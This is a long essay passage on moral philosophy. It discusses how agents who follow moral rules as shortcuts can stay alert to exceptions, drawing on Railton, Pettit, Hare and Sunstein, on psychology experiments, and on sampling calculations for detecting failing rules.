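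In *What is Morality for?*, Lieder, Cheung and Maier point out that the same scheme fits other ideals, including global consequentialism, which Greaves defends. Levine, Franklin and colleagues agree that someone could build a similar set of shortcuts for a utilitarian ideal. Kanwal and colleagues treat contractualism as one of several strategies for limiting computation, whereas Levine, Chater and colleagues treat reasoning about total welfare as a shortcut for working out what people would agree to.

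Evidence that people use shortcuts cannot settle which ideal they are approximating, because any shortcut will sometimes depart from its ideal. Seeing how their judgments change as they think harder would be more informative. They should become more inclined to share the stranger's money with the neighbour if their ideal is agreement, and to give it to charity if their ideal is total welfare. In Trujillo and colleagues' experiment, the participants who switched methods moved towards bargaining. This slightly favours agreement as the ideal, but the experiment compared bargaining only with following a rule.

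Kardos, in *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism*, doubts that the methods form such a neat hierarchy. He argues that computing capacity alone does not determine which method people use, because they prefer some kinds of judgment to others and their stored responses persist. The participants who always followed the rule or always bargained, whatever the stakes, support this view. An agent can still rank methods by effort when deciding which to use, but she should measure the effort in her own situation instead of assuming that applying a rule is always easier than asking a question.

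Lloyd argues in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that the theory cannot easily explain people's moral judgments about animals and future generations. Neither can negotiate with us, and a calf has almost nothing to offer in return for better treatment. Levine, Chater and colleagues had already excluded some duties from their theory, including the duty to care for one's own children, since an infant has very little bargaining power. They had also suggested two reasons why people feel obliged to those who cannot bargain. People may extend a habit of considerate treatment beyond the cases where it began, or they may want to show others that they would make good partners.

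These suggestions may explain why people care about animals, but they do not justify it. If concern for a calf is only a habit applied too widely, someone whose ideal is agreement should regard it as a mistake and try to lose it. Few people would accept that conclusion. She could instead follow Rawls and imagine bargainers who do not know who they will be. That would protect future people and animals if the bargainers might turn out to be among them. But she would have to decide whom to include before the bargaining began, so she could not settle that question by asking what the bargainers would agree to.

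## Staying alert without constant calculation

An agent who relies on shortcuts has to notice when one goes wrong, whichever ideal they stand in for. She could check every case, but in the example of the thousand promises this took more effort than it was worth. Constant checking can also do harm, because some of the good that comes from keeping a rule or loving a person exists only while the agent isn't asking whether doing so is for the best.

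### Benefits that calculation removes

Railton describes a competitive tennis player whose obsession with winning keeps him from playing his best. A professional tells him to devote himself to the game and think less about his performance. When he does, he plays better and comes to enjoy tennis for its own sake. He still wants to win and knows it, and he would have dropped the new approach if his play had not improved. But if he catches himself thinking that only winning matters, he knows that his old, unhelpful attitude is returning. Similarly, a tightrope walker must not think about how valuable it is to stay focused.

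In personal relationships, calculation can make a person's care worth less to the one who receives it, even if it doesn't change what he does. Railton's John, an attentive husband, explains his care for his wife Anne by saying that people should help each other when they are in a specially good position to do so, and that he knows her needs better than anyone else does. Anne might be hurt to hear this. Juan, whose trip to see Linda was discussed earlier, says that he loves his wife and that doing things for her means a lot to him. He doesn't add that the world is better for having such marriages until a friend presses him.

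Pettit (2023), in *A Morality Fit for Humans*, explains the difference by arguing that people can give some goods only by acting from the matching disposition. If someone helps a friend because this will improve the world, the friend receives the help but not the good of friendship. Respect and honesty work the same way. To give someone honesty, one has to tell her the truth because it is the truth.

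Philip Pettit and Geoffrey Brennan concluded from such cases in "Restrictive Consequentialism" (1986) that a consequentialist has reason to restrict her own calculations, because calculating removes some benefits and a mere readiness to calculate removes others. Calculating removes the benefit of a spontaneous kiss. The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin, quoted in Pettit's *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited* (2024), denied that a utilitarian lover should kiss "with an eye to a common weal". A lover who would stop and think in an emergency can still kiss spontaneously today. But Ann's readiness to reconsider her promise to drive Ben to hospital is enough to weaken his confidence in it.

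### The sophisticated consequentialist

Railton calls someone who handles this problem well a *sophisticated consequentialist*. Such a person has a standing commitment to leading the life with the best consequences of those available to him, but not to any particular way of making decisions. His motives meet a *counterfactual condition*, which concerns what he would do if things were different. For example, Juan ordinarily acts for Linda's sake and not because it is right, but he would seek a different sort of life if he did not think his was morally defensible.

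In this form, the condition is about Juan's beliefs, and a complacent person can meet it too easily. A man who has never examined his life may assume it is defensible, and he may also be someone who would change if he thought otherwise. Railton words the condition differently for a person who aims at his own happiness. The condition is then that he would act differently if his actions were incompatible with the happiest life open to him. This version is about the facts, so to meet it he has to find out when they change.

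Suppose Juan's firm moves him to Linda's city, and his habit of putting her first now mostly means neglecting a brother who needs him more. To meet the factual version of the condition, Juan has to notice his brother's need, see that it bears on how he lives, and be able to change. His devotion to Linda may make the need harder to notice. The tennis player has an easier task, because he can tell from his results every week whether the new approach is working.

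Railton concedes in a footnote that even committed sophisticated consequentialists will at best try to comply strictly with the condition, and that imperfect information alone makes it very unlikely that they will fully succeed. The concession is sensible, but it makes compliance a matter of degree. It then matters how serious a fault in his life Juan would notice, and how soon. Railton observes that inner conflicts and practical obstacles make us re-examine our basic commitments "rather more often than we'd like". That is plausible when a commitment makes the person himself unhappy, but less so when the losses fall on distant villagers he will never meet.

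### Control in the background

Pettit explains how an agent might stay alert by comparing an agent who acts with an intention to an air-conditioning system that keeps a room within set limits. The system controls the temperature because it would also have kept the room within those limits on a hotter or colder day. An agent can control for good consequences in a similar way while leaving most of her conduct to dispositions such as friendship. She remains on standby and goes back to weighing consequences if a "red flag" goes up. For example, she helps a friend move to a new apartment without deliberating, but stops to think if he asks for help moving a body.

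Bernard Williams objected that people who follow rules in this spirit must still "keep an eye open for signs that a case may be exceptional". Elsewhere he imagined a man who can save only one of several people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Williams said the man has "one thought too many" if his motive includes the thought that it is permissible to save one's wife in such a situation. Pettit replies that an agent can act as long as no red flag appears, without checking each time that there is none. This seems right, since a sleeping mother can wake when her baby cries without having spent the night asking herself whether the baby is crying.

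The reply removes the extra thought, but the agent is still ready to have it, and that readiness alone can spoil some benefits. To see how much this matters, suppose a friend asks for help 200 times over the years. Helping with an ordinary request adds 1 unit of good, plus 1 more if the help comes without hesitation. Two of the requests are exceptions, where helping would lose 50 units. Stopping to check always reveals whether a request is an exception, but it removes the extra unit. Red flags appear in 8 of the 200 cases, including one of the two exceptions.

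| Policy | Ordinary requests | Exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always help | 198 × 2 = 396 | −100 | 296 |
| Check every request | 198 × 1 = 198 | 0 | 198 |
| Check only after a red flag | 191 × 2 + 7 × 1 = 389 | −50 | 339 |

The third policy does best if being on standby doesn't affect the friendship. But suppose the friend senses that her help is conditional, and this reduces the extra unit each time she helps without checking. Standby is then better than always helping only if at least 77% of that unit remains.

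Pettit's own account of friendship limits how sensitive the red flags can be. His 2023 paper says that a friend must give help that she would have given even if it had not served her philanthropic aims. Someone who withdrew whenever helping fell slightly short of the best would fail this test, so only serious losses can count as red flags. He also admits that an agent can be sure of noticing red flags only if she is sensitive to the full range of things that matter. A loyal friend with no sense of justice might not see the body as a red flag.

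### Warning signs and what they miss

A red flag has to be something the agent can recognise before she has worked out whether the case is an exception. Several kinds of warning sign are available, and each has gaps:

| Warning sign | Exceptions it misses | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Two rules conflict | Cases where all the agent's rules agree and all are wrong | Clashes where either choice would do |
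| The circumstances are unfamiliar | Familiar cases that the rule has always handled badly | New details that make no difference |
| The stakes are high | Small losses that keep recurring | Grave cases where the rule is plainly right |
| Somebody complains | Harm to those who cannot complain or do not know about it | Complaints from people who would gain from an exception |
| The agent feels compunction | Cases where keeping the rule does the harm | Cases where breaking the rule is right |

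Hare thought conflicts between rules do the most to force people to think critically, as when the father has to choose between the picnic and his friend from Australia. But he added that the same question can arise without a conflict. A doctor whose training, colleagues and sympathies all favour hiding a grave diagnosis will feel no conflict, even if her patients would rather know. Unfamiliarity is hard to use as a signal because every situation is new in some respect, so the agent needs to know which differences matter. High stakes draw attention to single disasters, but not to small losses that add up. Complaints can reveal harm the agent would never have noticed, but some of those who are harmed, such as calves and future people, cannot complain.

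Compunction is the unease that a well-brought-up person feels before or while breaking a rule, whereas remorse comes only afterwards. Hare thinks lie detectors depend on compunction, because lying changes the electrical properties of a person's skin, and he is glad that his own skin reacts this way. He also discusses the film *The Cruel Sea*, where the commander of a warship must decide whether to drop depth charges on an enemy submarine. Dropping them will kill shipwreck survivors in the water, but otherwise the submarine will escape and sink more ships. The commander drops them and suffers anguish, and Hare says we would think worse of him if he felt none.

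The commander's anguish does not show that he chose wrongly, just as Hare's guilt about lying to the Berlin guards did not show that he should have told the truth. Someone who feels equally uneasy whether breaking a rule is right or wrong cannot tell from her unease which it is. The unease can still make her re-examine an argument for breaking the rule, which is useful if she tends to "cook" such arguments. But it cannot alert her that *keeping* a rule is a mistake. The commander might have felt no compunction if he had spared the men in the water without a second thought.

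Using more signs catches more exceptions but also adds false alarms. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 promises are exceptions, and that a sign appears in 60% of exceptions and 5% of ordinary cases. It flags 18 exceptions and about 48 ordinary promises, so a flagged promise has a 27% chance of being an exception. A second sign that is just as reliable, and independent of the first, would flag about 7 of the remaining exceptions and 46 more ordinary promises. Only 13.5% of these new cases are exceptions, which is below the 15% threshold that made deliberation worthwhile in the earlier example. The agent would therefore do better to ignore the second sign when it appears alone.

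### Do people notice moral conflicts?

Background control works only if people can notice that something is wrong before they start to deliberate. An influential theory of moral judgment, associated with the psychologist Joshua Greene, gives reason to doubt that they can. It holds that people refuse to harm others because of fast, effortless intuition, and that they need slow, effortful thinking to see that the consequences might justify harm. If so, someone who follows a rule intuitively might not notice the reasons against following it, and so would have no prompt to think further.

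The psychologists Michał Białek and Wim De Neys tested this with four stories like the trolley problem. Each story had a conflict version, in which participants could sacrifice one person to save five, and a control version, in which they could sacrifice five to save one. Everybody has reason to refuse in the control version, whether they care about rules or consequences. While answering, half the participants had to remember a simple line of dots. The others had to remember five scattered dots, which takes up much of the working memory that slow thinking needs.

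The first study had 191 participants after the researchers excluded people who remembered the patterns badly. In the conflict version, participants chose to make the sacrifice 80% of the time. When they refused, they were 0.66 points less confident on a seven-point scale than when they refused in the control version. The harder memory task did not significantly change this difference. In a second study, 141 participants judged whether the sacrifice was morally acceptable, and those who said no were 0.64 points less confident. In a third study, the researchers asked people directly how difficult and conflicted their decision felt, and the memory task again did not reduce their sensitivity to conflict.

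These results suggest that people who keep to a rule can register the reasons against it without much effort. But only 48 people in the first study and 64 in the second refused and could be compared across both versions, so the studies could easily have missed a moderate effect of the memory task. The findings on response times were less consistent than those on confidence. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people who refused were also slower in the conflict version, but the later studies found no clear delay, perhaps because their timings included some reading time.

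Another method supports the main finding. In 2013, Gregory Koop asked people to answer moral dilemmas by moving a mouse pointer to one of two corners of a screen. In conflict cases, the pointer's path curved more towards the rejected answer, equally so for people who refused the sacrifice and those who accepted it. Burcu Gürçay and Jonathan Baron later replicated the result.

Researchers agree less about how mental effort affects the final choice. In Białek and De Neys's first study, the harder memory task made people less willing to sacrifice one person for five, but in the second it did not make them less likely to approve of the sacrifice. Bertram Gawronski and colleagues concluded in 2017 that such tasks make people more reluctant to act at all, without making them less sensitive to consequences.

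All these experiments made the conflict easy to notice, because the stories stated how many people would die on each side. Real exceptions seldom come with such figures, and the doctor who hides a diagnosis isn't told beforehand that her patient would rather know. The evidence therefore supports the idea that people notice conflicts between considerations they are already aware of, but it doesn't show that they notice when an important consideration is missing.

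Valerie Thompson and colleagues studied a more general signal in 2011. They asked people to answer a reasoning problem quickly, rate how right the answer felt, and then answer again with no time limit. When the first answer felt less right, people spent longer reconsidering it and were more likely to change it. A weak *feeling of rightness* could be what prompts an agent on standby to deliberate. But the feeling depended partly on how easily the answer came to mind, and it was a poor guide to whether the answer was correct. Long practice makes a rule's answer come easily, so that answer may feel right even in an exception that looks like an ordinary case.

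Stopping to think may not bring people closer to their ideal. De Neys (2020), in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, warns against assuming that slow thinking is correct by definition. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports a study in which people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms, but no more sensitive to consequences. A consequentialist who reflects might therefore become more convinced that she should follow her rule, even when the case is an exception.

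### A divided mind

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams asked who is supposed to use a theory like Hare's, and when. One possibility is that some people understand the theory and teach everyone else rules that the teachers don't believe in. Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the official residences of British colonial governors. The other possibility is that each person uses the theory when reflecting and the rules at other times. When she reflects, she would regard her honesty as a device for producing good results, but in everyday life she would see lying as simply wrong. Williams doubted that anyone could keep these attitudes separate, because people cannot set their character aside when they reflect.

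Hare rejected the first arrangement because he thought that everyone is partly an archangel and partly a prole. Railton is less troubled by secrecy. He thinks a theory may be true even if people should not spread it, as in his story of the Kantian demon. He answers the worry that this would permit manipulation by saying that any decision procedure people could adopt might lead to it. That is true, but some procedures make manipulation more likely than others, and secrecy makes it harder to detect.

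The need to monitor rules is another reason not to let only an elite know what the rules are for. The people who follow a rule are often the first to see it fail, but they can recognise the failure only if they know the rule's purpose. A nurse who knows that visiting hours are short to prevent infection can report that infections are no lower on wards that enforce them. If she has learnt only that it is wrong to admit visitors in the evening, she has no reason to compare infection rates.

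Railton could answer the charge of a divided mind by pointing to the tennis player, who knows that he wants to win and is still absorbed in the game. This shows that a person can have both attitudes without deceiving himself. But the player would usually choose the same shots whether he was playing for love of the game or to win, whereas Juan knows that he would spend the train fare differently if he followed his moral theory rather than his love for Linda. People do seem able to live with some division of this kind. Most parents can learn an evolutionary explanation of their love for their children without loving them any less. How much division people can bear is a psychological question, and it probably depends on how often the two attitudes conflict.

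McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, argues that because Hare's rules are simple and life is complicated, people would often find that two rules clash or that no rule applies. Each time, they would have to reason as act utilitarians, and they would often reach conclusions that their upbringing had taught them to find abhorrent. McDonough thinks that teaching children both the rules and act utilitarianism would leave them with a paralysing inner conflict, which is what he means by "schizophrenic".

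McDonough also uses an objection from the philosopher J. O. Urmson, who found it absurd to describe the picnic case as a conflict of rules, since hardly anyone has a strict rule about showing friends round town. The father has various reasons on each side, and the general welfare is only one of them. He can weigh them without choosing arbitrarily or calculating what is best for everyone. McDonough prefers an Aristotelian education, in which rules are like crutches that people stop needing as their judgment matures.

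McDonough is probably right that conflicts are common, so Hare's rules save less effort. But an agent who meets a conflict can use practised judgment, which is itself an approximation, and keep calculation for cases where a mistake would be serious. Hare complained that people who talk of "weighing" intuitions never clearly explain how to do it, and that they can always find enough prejudices to support any answer. Practised judgment may avoid this danger, but we would have to compare its results with those of simpler rules to find out.

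### Friendship held on a condition

Dean Cocking and Justin Oakley objected in 1995 that a sophisticated consequentialist cannot be a true friend, however warm her motives are. Even if she never thinks about the general good when she is with her friend, she would end the friendship if she came to believe that it did not serve that good. In their view, whether someone is a true friend depends partly on the conditions under which she would end the friendship, and this condition rules out true friendship.

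Railton answers much of this objection. He argues that a person can be committed to someone for her own sake without being committed unconditionally. Otherwise nobody could be committed in this way to both a spouse and a child, since at most one commitment could prevail when the two conflict. He adds that moral character often matters in relationships. Linda may love Juan partly because he would not put her before everything else. A critic would have to show that this particular condition on Juan's commitment would ruin their marriage.

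This is persuasive for some conditions. Few people would think less of a friendship because it would end if one friend became a torturer. But Cocking and Oakley can answer that this condition concerns what the friend is like, whereas a consequentialist might leave a blameless friend because she could do more good elsewhere. When discussing people who pursue their own happiness, Railton himself concedes that what a commitment depends on probably matters, as well as how contingent it is.

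So how secure the friendship is depends on what "morally defensible" means in the condition. If it means that no better life is available, the friendship is at risk whenever the agent discovers a slightly better use of her time. The friendship can survive many such discoveries if her life only has to be not much worse than the best available. Railton can defend this looser reading on consequentialist grounds, because people who drop their friends for small gains are unlikely to do much good in the long run.

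Even under the looser condition, the consequentialist's friendship remains conditional, and an unconditional friendship may have a value that no alert consequentialist can share. Railton accepts, similarly, that the happiest people may be those who would knowingly choose a less happy life for something else, and that a person who wants to be happy might then have reason to stop believing that happiness is what matters. A consequentialist could likewise have reason to give up her theory for the sake of her friendships. But she would then lose her reason to reconsider a friendship that was doing serious harm, unless she found another in her new beliefs.

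## Finding out that a rule is failing and repairing it

An agent who is willing to reconsider her rules still needs evidence that one is failing, and moral mistakes are hard to observe. A navigator with bad tables can run aground, but someone who keeps a promise she should have broken may see no sign of her mistake. If keeping the promise feels wrong, the rule may be bad, or it may be a good rule that is uncomfortable to follow.

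### Evidence of moral error

Psychologists who study factual judgment can often show people their mistakes. Most people guess that four pages of a novel contain more words ending in "ing" than words with "n" as the second-to-last letter, although every word ending in "ing" has "n" as its second-to-last letter. In "Moral Heuristics" (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that people make similar mistakes in ethics when they take simple rules that usually work well and apply them where the reasons for the rules no longer hold. But he admitted that facts and logic seldom expose a moral mistake so plainly.

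One of Sunstein's best examples comes from experiments by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff, in which participants chose between two equally priced cars. Drivers of the first car had a 2% chance of dying in a serious crash. Drivers of the second had a 1% chance, plus a 0.01% chance that the airbag would kill them. Over two-thirds of participants chose the first car, though people preferred a 1.01% risk to a 2% risk when none of the risk came from a safety device. He thinks those who chose the first car were following a rule against rewarding betrayals of trust, which makes sense for babysitters and security guards but not for airbags.

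Koehler and Gershoff replied that the choice may be reasonable, because a safety device that kills also destroys people's trust in manufacturers and makes them feel more vulnerable. Sunstein called this circular, since the further harm exists only because people are averse to such betrayals. His objection doesn't fully answer them, because distress is bad even when it has a foolish cause. A better objection is about the size of the harm. The second car prevents 100 deaths for every one that its airbag causes, so the first car is the better choice only if each airbag death does as much additional harm as 99 ordinary deaths, which hardly anyone would accept.

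This example is persuasive because everyone agrees that airbags are for saving lives. Many of Sunstein's other examples depend on what he calls weak consequentialism, the view that consequences are relevant, other things being equal. The legal scholar Matthew Adler pointed out that this view is too weak to show that anyone has made a mistake. A person could agree that consequences are relevant but think retribution always matters more. The psychologist Jonathan Baron urged Sunstein to adopt utilitarianism openly. Peter Singer thought the article helped utilitarians anyway, because it gives people a reason to distrust the intuitions that critics use against utilitarianism.

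An agent who has settled on an ideal standard can avoid much of this dispute. As Adler noted, any plausible moral theory allows that people make hasty judgments that conflict with it, so she can check her rule against her own standard. But she must still decide whether the rule stands in for something else or is part of the standard. The legal scholar Barbara Fried gives the example of a child who falls down a well. People will spend millions on the rescue but refuse to spend a tenth as much on safety measures that would save a hundred lives. They may be misapplying a rule about saving lives, or they may think it wrong in itself to stand by while someone they can see is dying. Fried suggests asking whether they still think this is wrong in itself after comparing that view with their other principles. If they do, the number of lives lost is not evidence against their view.

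Gigerenzer (2010), in *Moral Satisficing*, argues that the mistake may instead lie in the calculation used to check the rule. For example, an investor can divide her savings equally among 50 funds or use a standard method to calculate the best mix. The method needs about 500 years of market data before it does better than equal shares, because estimates from less data contain large errors. Similarly, when a moral rule and a careful calculation disagree, the calculation may be the less reliable of the two. Gigerenzer holds that such rules are good or bad only relative to the environment in which people use them. Sunstein could accept this, since he also thinks sound rules go wrong outside their usual context, and he did not claim that people would be better off without them.

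### Ways of testing a verdict

An agent can begin by reconsidering the same case, slowly or in different words. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, participants imagined a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. Most preferred a programme that would certainly save 200 to one with a one-third chance of saving everybody. When the researchers described the same programmes in terms of deaths, so that 400 people would certainly die under the first, most participants preferred the gamble.

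This is good evidence that the wording influenced people's verdicts, and no plausible ideal standard makes the right answer depend on wording. But it isn't evidence that anyone chose badly. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so someone who wants to maximise that average has no regret whichever she chooses. A test for inconsistency can show that a method of judging is unreliable without showing which verdict is wrong or how much the unreliability matters.

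Thinking again may also leave a mistake in place. The psychologist Ilana Ritov describes people who believe they must never trade a certain value, such as preserving species, for anything else. They may refuse to cause the extinction of one species to save five, even when they know exactly what will happen. When people change their minds, the new judgment may be no better. In pilot studies by Philip Tetlock, opposition to genetically designed babies fell when participants imagined that China had raised its population's average IQ to 165. They may have noticed a consequence they had overlooked, or just been afraid of falling behind.

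David Pizarro and Eric Uhlmann proposed counting a judgment as an error only if the person would reject it on reflection. They cite a study in which managers judged an employee for failing to mail a package on time, and were harsher when the consequences happened to be severe. When they considered how they would have reacted to mild consequences, liberal managers reduced the punishment, but conservative managers thought it right for the consequences to count. This approach lets an agent check whether she is following her own standard, but it cannot reveal a mistake she would go on defending.

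Other people can help judge whether a rule is failing, especially if they have nothing to gain from the answer. But they may follow the same faulty rule. Baron and Ritov asked people, including a group of judges, to set penalties for companies whose vaccines or birth control pills had harmed someone. Most set the same penalty whether it would lead the company to make a safer product or to stop production and leave only less safe products on the market. Sunstein concludes that they were punishing in proportion to their outrage and ignoring the penalty's effects.

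The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson offered another explanation, that people who take on the role of a court may be following a sensible division of labour. Courts decide what a defendant deserves and leave the wider consequences to legislatures and government agencies, which have better information about them. This is plausible, but a related study of penalties for dumping hazardous waste counts somewhat against it. Most participants in that study, who included legislators as well as judges, again ignored the effects of the penalty.

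A third kind of test uses predictions. Before the agent follows her rule, she can write down what she expects to happen, so that she can't adjust her expectations afterwards to suit the result. She sees only the results of her own choice, so if she keeps a promise, she never finds out what breaking it would have done. Comparing groups that follow different rules partly solves this problem, as when hospital wards with different visiting hours compare their infection rates. She also has to look at many cases, because a sound decision can turn out badly by chance.

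Some failures can't be seen by looking at any single case. Gigerenzer discusses parents who divide their time equally among their children every day, aiming to give each child the same total over childhood. Suppose they have one unit of time to give each year, their children are born three years apart, and each child leaves home at 18. With two children, each receives 10.5 units. With three, the eldest and youngest receive 8.5 each, but the middle child receives only 7, because she never has her parents to herself. If the parents reviewed any particular day, they would find that they had followed their rule. They would discover the problem only by comparing the totals with their goal.

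The agent can also ask whether the facts that justified a rule still hold. Sunstein applies this test to emissions trading, in which companies buy and sell permits to pollute. He thinks people object to it because they believe nobody should be allowed to pay to do wrong. That rule makes sense for assault, which should never happen. But some pollution comes from producing things worth having, such as electricity, so the right amount of pollution is not zero.

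The political theorist Michael Sandel objects to such permits because they remove the stigma from polluting. If he is right, the rule against paying to do wrong has a second purpose, which Sunstein's argument leaves out. Researchers could investigate whether permits make people more tolerant of pollution. An agent can check a rule's justification before the rule does any harm, but she needs to know all of the rule's purposes.

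### Checking a sample

These tests take effort, so the agent must choose which cases to examine. The person in the earlier example makes 1,000 promises, 30 of which are exceptions, and deliberates only when she notices a warning sign. The sign appears in 50 cases, including 24 of the exceptions. If she reviews only those 50, she will never find the other 6 exceptions, however careful she is. The sign will also seem to identify every exception, because she will only know about the exceptions that had it. She therefore needs a sample check, in which she reviews some cases chosen at random or by their stakes.

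Suppose she reviews 100 promises at random. If 3% of promises are exceptions, she has about a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.97^100). But she will already have flagged most of the exceptions in such a sample. To find the others, she should sample the 950 promises that had no warning sign. If she checks 100 of these, she has only a 49% chance of finding any of the 6 exceptions. She would need to check about 370 for a 95% chance.

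If each check uses up 1 unit of good, 370 checks use up about six times the 60 units she loses through the missed exceptions. The search is worthwhile only if what she learns improves her decisions about many later promises.

She can also learn from a sample with no exceptions. If the true rate of exceptions is r, the chance of finding none in n checks is (1 − r)^n, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. A clean sample of 100 is therefore good evidence that the rate is at most about 3%, and a clean sample of 300 is good evidence that it is at most about 1%. She cannot show that a rule has no exceptions, however many clean checks she makes.

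A rule that was good when she adopted it may get worse as circumstances change. Suppose she reviews a sample every month and wants to know if the exception rate has risen from 3% to 10%. She could treat a certain number of exceptions as an alarm:

| Alarm | Chance of an alarm if the rate is still 3% | Chance of an alarm if the rate is now 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more in 50 checks | 19% | 89% |
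| 4 or more in 50 checks | 6% | 75% |
| 5 or more in 50 checks | 2% | 57% |
| 7 or more in 100 checks | 3% | 88% |

With 50 checks, she can reduce false alarms only by missing more real changes. Doubling the sample reduces both errors. A 6% chance of a false alarm each month gives her a 54% chance of at least one over 12 months, so she should respond to an alarm by taking a second sample before she changes anything. At the old rate, two samples of 50 would both reach the alarm threshold of 4 only about 0.4% of the time, compared with 56% at the new rate.

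Even if the rate really rose to 10%, she should not abandon the rule. Over 1,000 promises, she would lose 1,000 units by always keeping them and 1,500 by always deliberating. The alarm is a reason to find out which promises are going wrong.

### When the check is wrong

So far, the calculations have assumed that she recognises an exception whenever she checks one. If her checks are wrong 5% of the time, she will find more exceptions than there are. With a true rate of 3%, the share of promises that appear to be exceptions is

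0.03 × 0.95 + 0.97 × 0.05 = 7.7%

and 63% of these are not exceptions at all. An alarm at 4 in 50 would now go off more than half the time even if nothing had changed. She could raise the threshold to 7, which would reduce false alarms to about 9%, but she would then notice a rise to 10% only 56% of the time.

A second check of the apparent exceptions helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. In 1,000 reviewed promises, about 77 appear to be exceptions, of which 28.5 are real and 48.5 are not. If a second person examines those 77 and is also wrong 5% of the time, she will confirm about 27 of the real exceptions and 2 or 3 of the others. About 92% of the confirmed exceptions are then real, compared with 37% after the first check.

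Now suppose that half of the false exceptions come from an assumption both people share, such as the belief that promises to relatives don't count. The second person will confirm all of those, so only about 52% of the confirmed exceptions will be real. A less accurate checker whose mistakes are independent would be more useful. If she were wrong 10% of the time, 84% of the exceptions she confirmed would be real.

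Shared bias also hides failures. Suppose a doctor's rule is to hide grave diagnoses from patients, and colleagues with the same training review her decisions. If real exceptions to the rule make up 3% of cases and the colleagues recognise only one in ten of them, they have only a 26% chance of finding any in 100 cases. Finding none would be consistent with a true exception rate as high as 30%, yet the colleagues might sincerely report that the rule was working well.

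Patients would make different mistakes. They may exaggerate harm to themselves, but they can say whether they would rather have known. Levine and colleagues raise a similar issue for AI systems that rely on the stored results of past agreements, and leave open how best to consult the people affected again. A checker can also avoid some of the agent's bias by examining a case without knowing what she decided or what she stood to gain. This helps against self-serving deliberation, but not against assumptions everyone in the group has learnt.

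### Looking for rare disasters

Random checks are a poor way to find rare disasters. Suppose a rule leads to a disaster in one case in 10,000, and each disaster loses 100,000 units of good. The average loss is 10 units per case, as bad as making the wrong choice about every ordinary promise. Yet a hundred random checks have only about a 1% chance of including a disaster.

Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018) recognise in *Over-Representation of Extreme Events in Decision Making* that people who imagine what might happen face the same problem. In their Russian roulette case, discussed earlier, ten imagined plays include a death only 84% of the time. In their model, people are more likely to imagine extremely good or bad outcomes.

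Suppose someone imagines death in half of the plays instead of one-sixth. The chance that ten imagined plays include no death falls to 0.1%. But death now comes to mind three times as often as it should, so she has to give each imagined death a third of its normal weight. Similarly, each harmless play needs five-thirds of its normal weight. If a harmless play is worth 1 and death is worth −1,000, five of each give an average of

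(5 × 5/3 × 1 − 5 × 1/3 × 1,000)/10 = −165.8

which is the true expected value of playing. Without the weights, she would get −499.5, about three times too bad.

In this case she should refuse to play either way, but forgetting the weights can distort other decisions. Lieder, Hsu and Griffiths (2016), in *Overweighting extreme events reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, use their model to explain why people overestimate how often extreme events happen. They mention that 38% of Americans said the attacks of 11 September 2001 made them less likely to travel overseas. They argue that some bias can be worth accepting when people have time to imagine only a few outcomes, because random variation causes larger errors in small samples. This is persuasive as a defence of how people search for dangers, but weaker as a defence of the resulting beliefs about frequency, which people may later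 use to make other decisions.

Sample checks have the same problem and can be fixed the same way. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 promises concern health or safety, and the agent has time for 50 checks. A random sample would miss all 20 about 35% of the time. She could check all 20 and choose the other 30 at random from the remaining 980. If she finds 2 exceptions among the serious promises and 1 among the others, 6% of her sample are exceptions. But she should estimate the overall rate at about 3.5%, because the 1 exception among the 30 ordinary promises she checked represents about 33 among all 980.

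The number of exceptions is also a poor measure of the regret. If a wrong choice loses 1,000 units in a serious case and 10 in an ordinary one, the two serious exceptions lose 2,000 units, while the estimated 33 ordinary ones lose about 330. So she should first repair how she handles serious promises. But she should keep checking some promises at random, because small losses can add up and she may misjudge which promises are serious.

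Reviewing past cases can't reveal a disaster that hasn't happened yet, so an agent also needs to consider imaginary cases. Sunstein distrusts the strange cases that philosophers invent, because rules that work in ordinary life may give unreliable verdicts in them. The legal scholar John Mikhail replied that psychologists often learn how the mind works by showing people unfamiliar things. Both can be right, since a strange case may reveal how people judge without showing that they judge correctly. An agent monitoring a rule should estimate how likely and how harmful an imagined disaster would be. Those estimates are much better evidence about the rule than whether following it in that case feels right.

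### Choosing a repair

A single failure seldom shows that a rule needs repair. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn, John-Mark Frost and Greg Maio point out that every legal rule eventually handles some case badly, so legal systems add exceptions, and then exceptions to the exceptions. Someone who makes 1,000 promises should expect about 30 exceptions even if her rule is still as good as when she adopted it. A repair is more likely to help if the failures share a feature she can recognise in advance, or if one of them was a disaster.

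Suppose her checks suggest that promises she made years ago go wrong unusually often. Among the promises without a warning sign, 20 are old, and she should break 4 of them. As before, a wrong choice loses 10 units, and deliberating uses up 1 unit and gives the wrong answer 5% of the time:

| What she does with the 20 old promises | Loss |
|---|---|
| Keeps them all, as before | 4 × 10 = 40 |
| Adds an exception to the rule and breaks them all | 16 × 10 = 160 |
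| Treats age as a new warning sign and deliberates | 20 + 1 × 10 = 30 |

An exception would correct every failure she had found, but it would be four times as bad as leaving the rule alone. A new warning sign would be slightly better than no change. It has to meet the same 15% threshold as before, but if she should break more than 85% of the promises with some feature, she loses less by making an exception for them than by deliberating about each one. For example, she can safely make an exception for promises that the other person no longer wants her to keep.

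She can also improve her warning signs with practice, even if she can't put them into words. Agrawal and Danks note that chess beginners may follow general principles too rigidly, but that a little training teaches them to recognise when to set one aside. Promises offer less feedback than chess, so she will learn more slowly.

Narrowing a rule's scope makes more sense when the facts that justify the rule are missing from a whole class of cases. People could apply the rule against rewarding betrayal only to those they trust, such as babysitters, and choose airbags only by how many lives they save. This limit is easier to remember than a list of exceptions because it follows from the rule's purpose. But an agent who wants to avoid a rule may persuade herself that her case falls outside it, so the limit should depend on something others can check, such as whether she is applying the rule to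 a person or a device.

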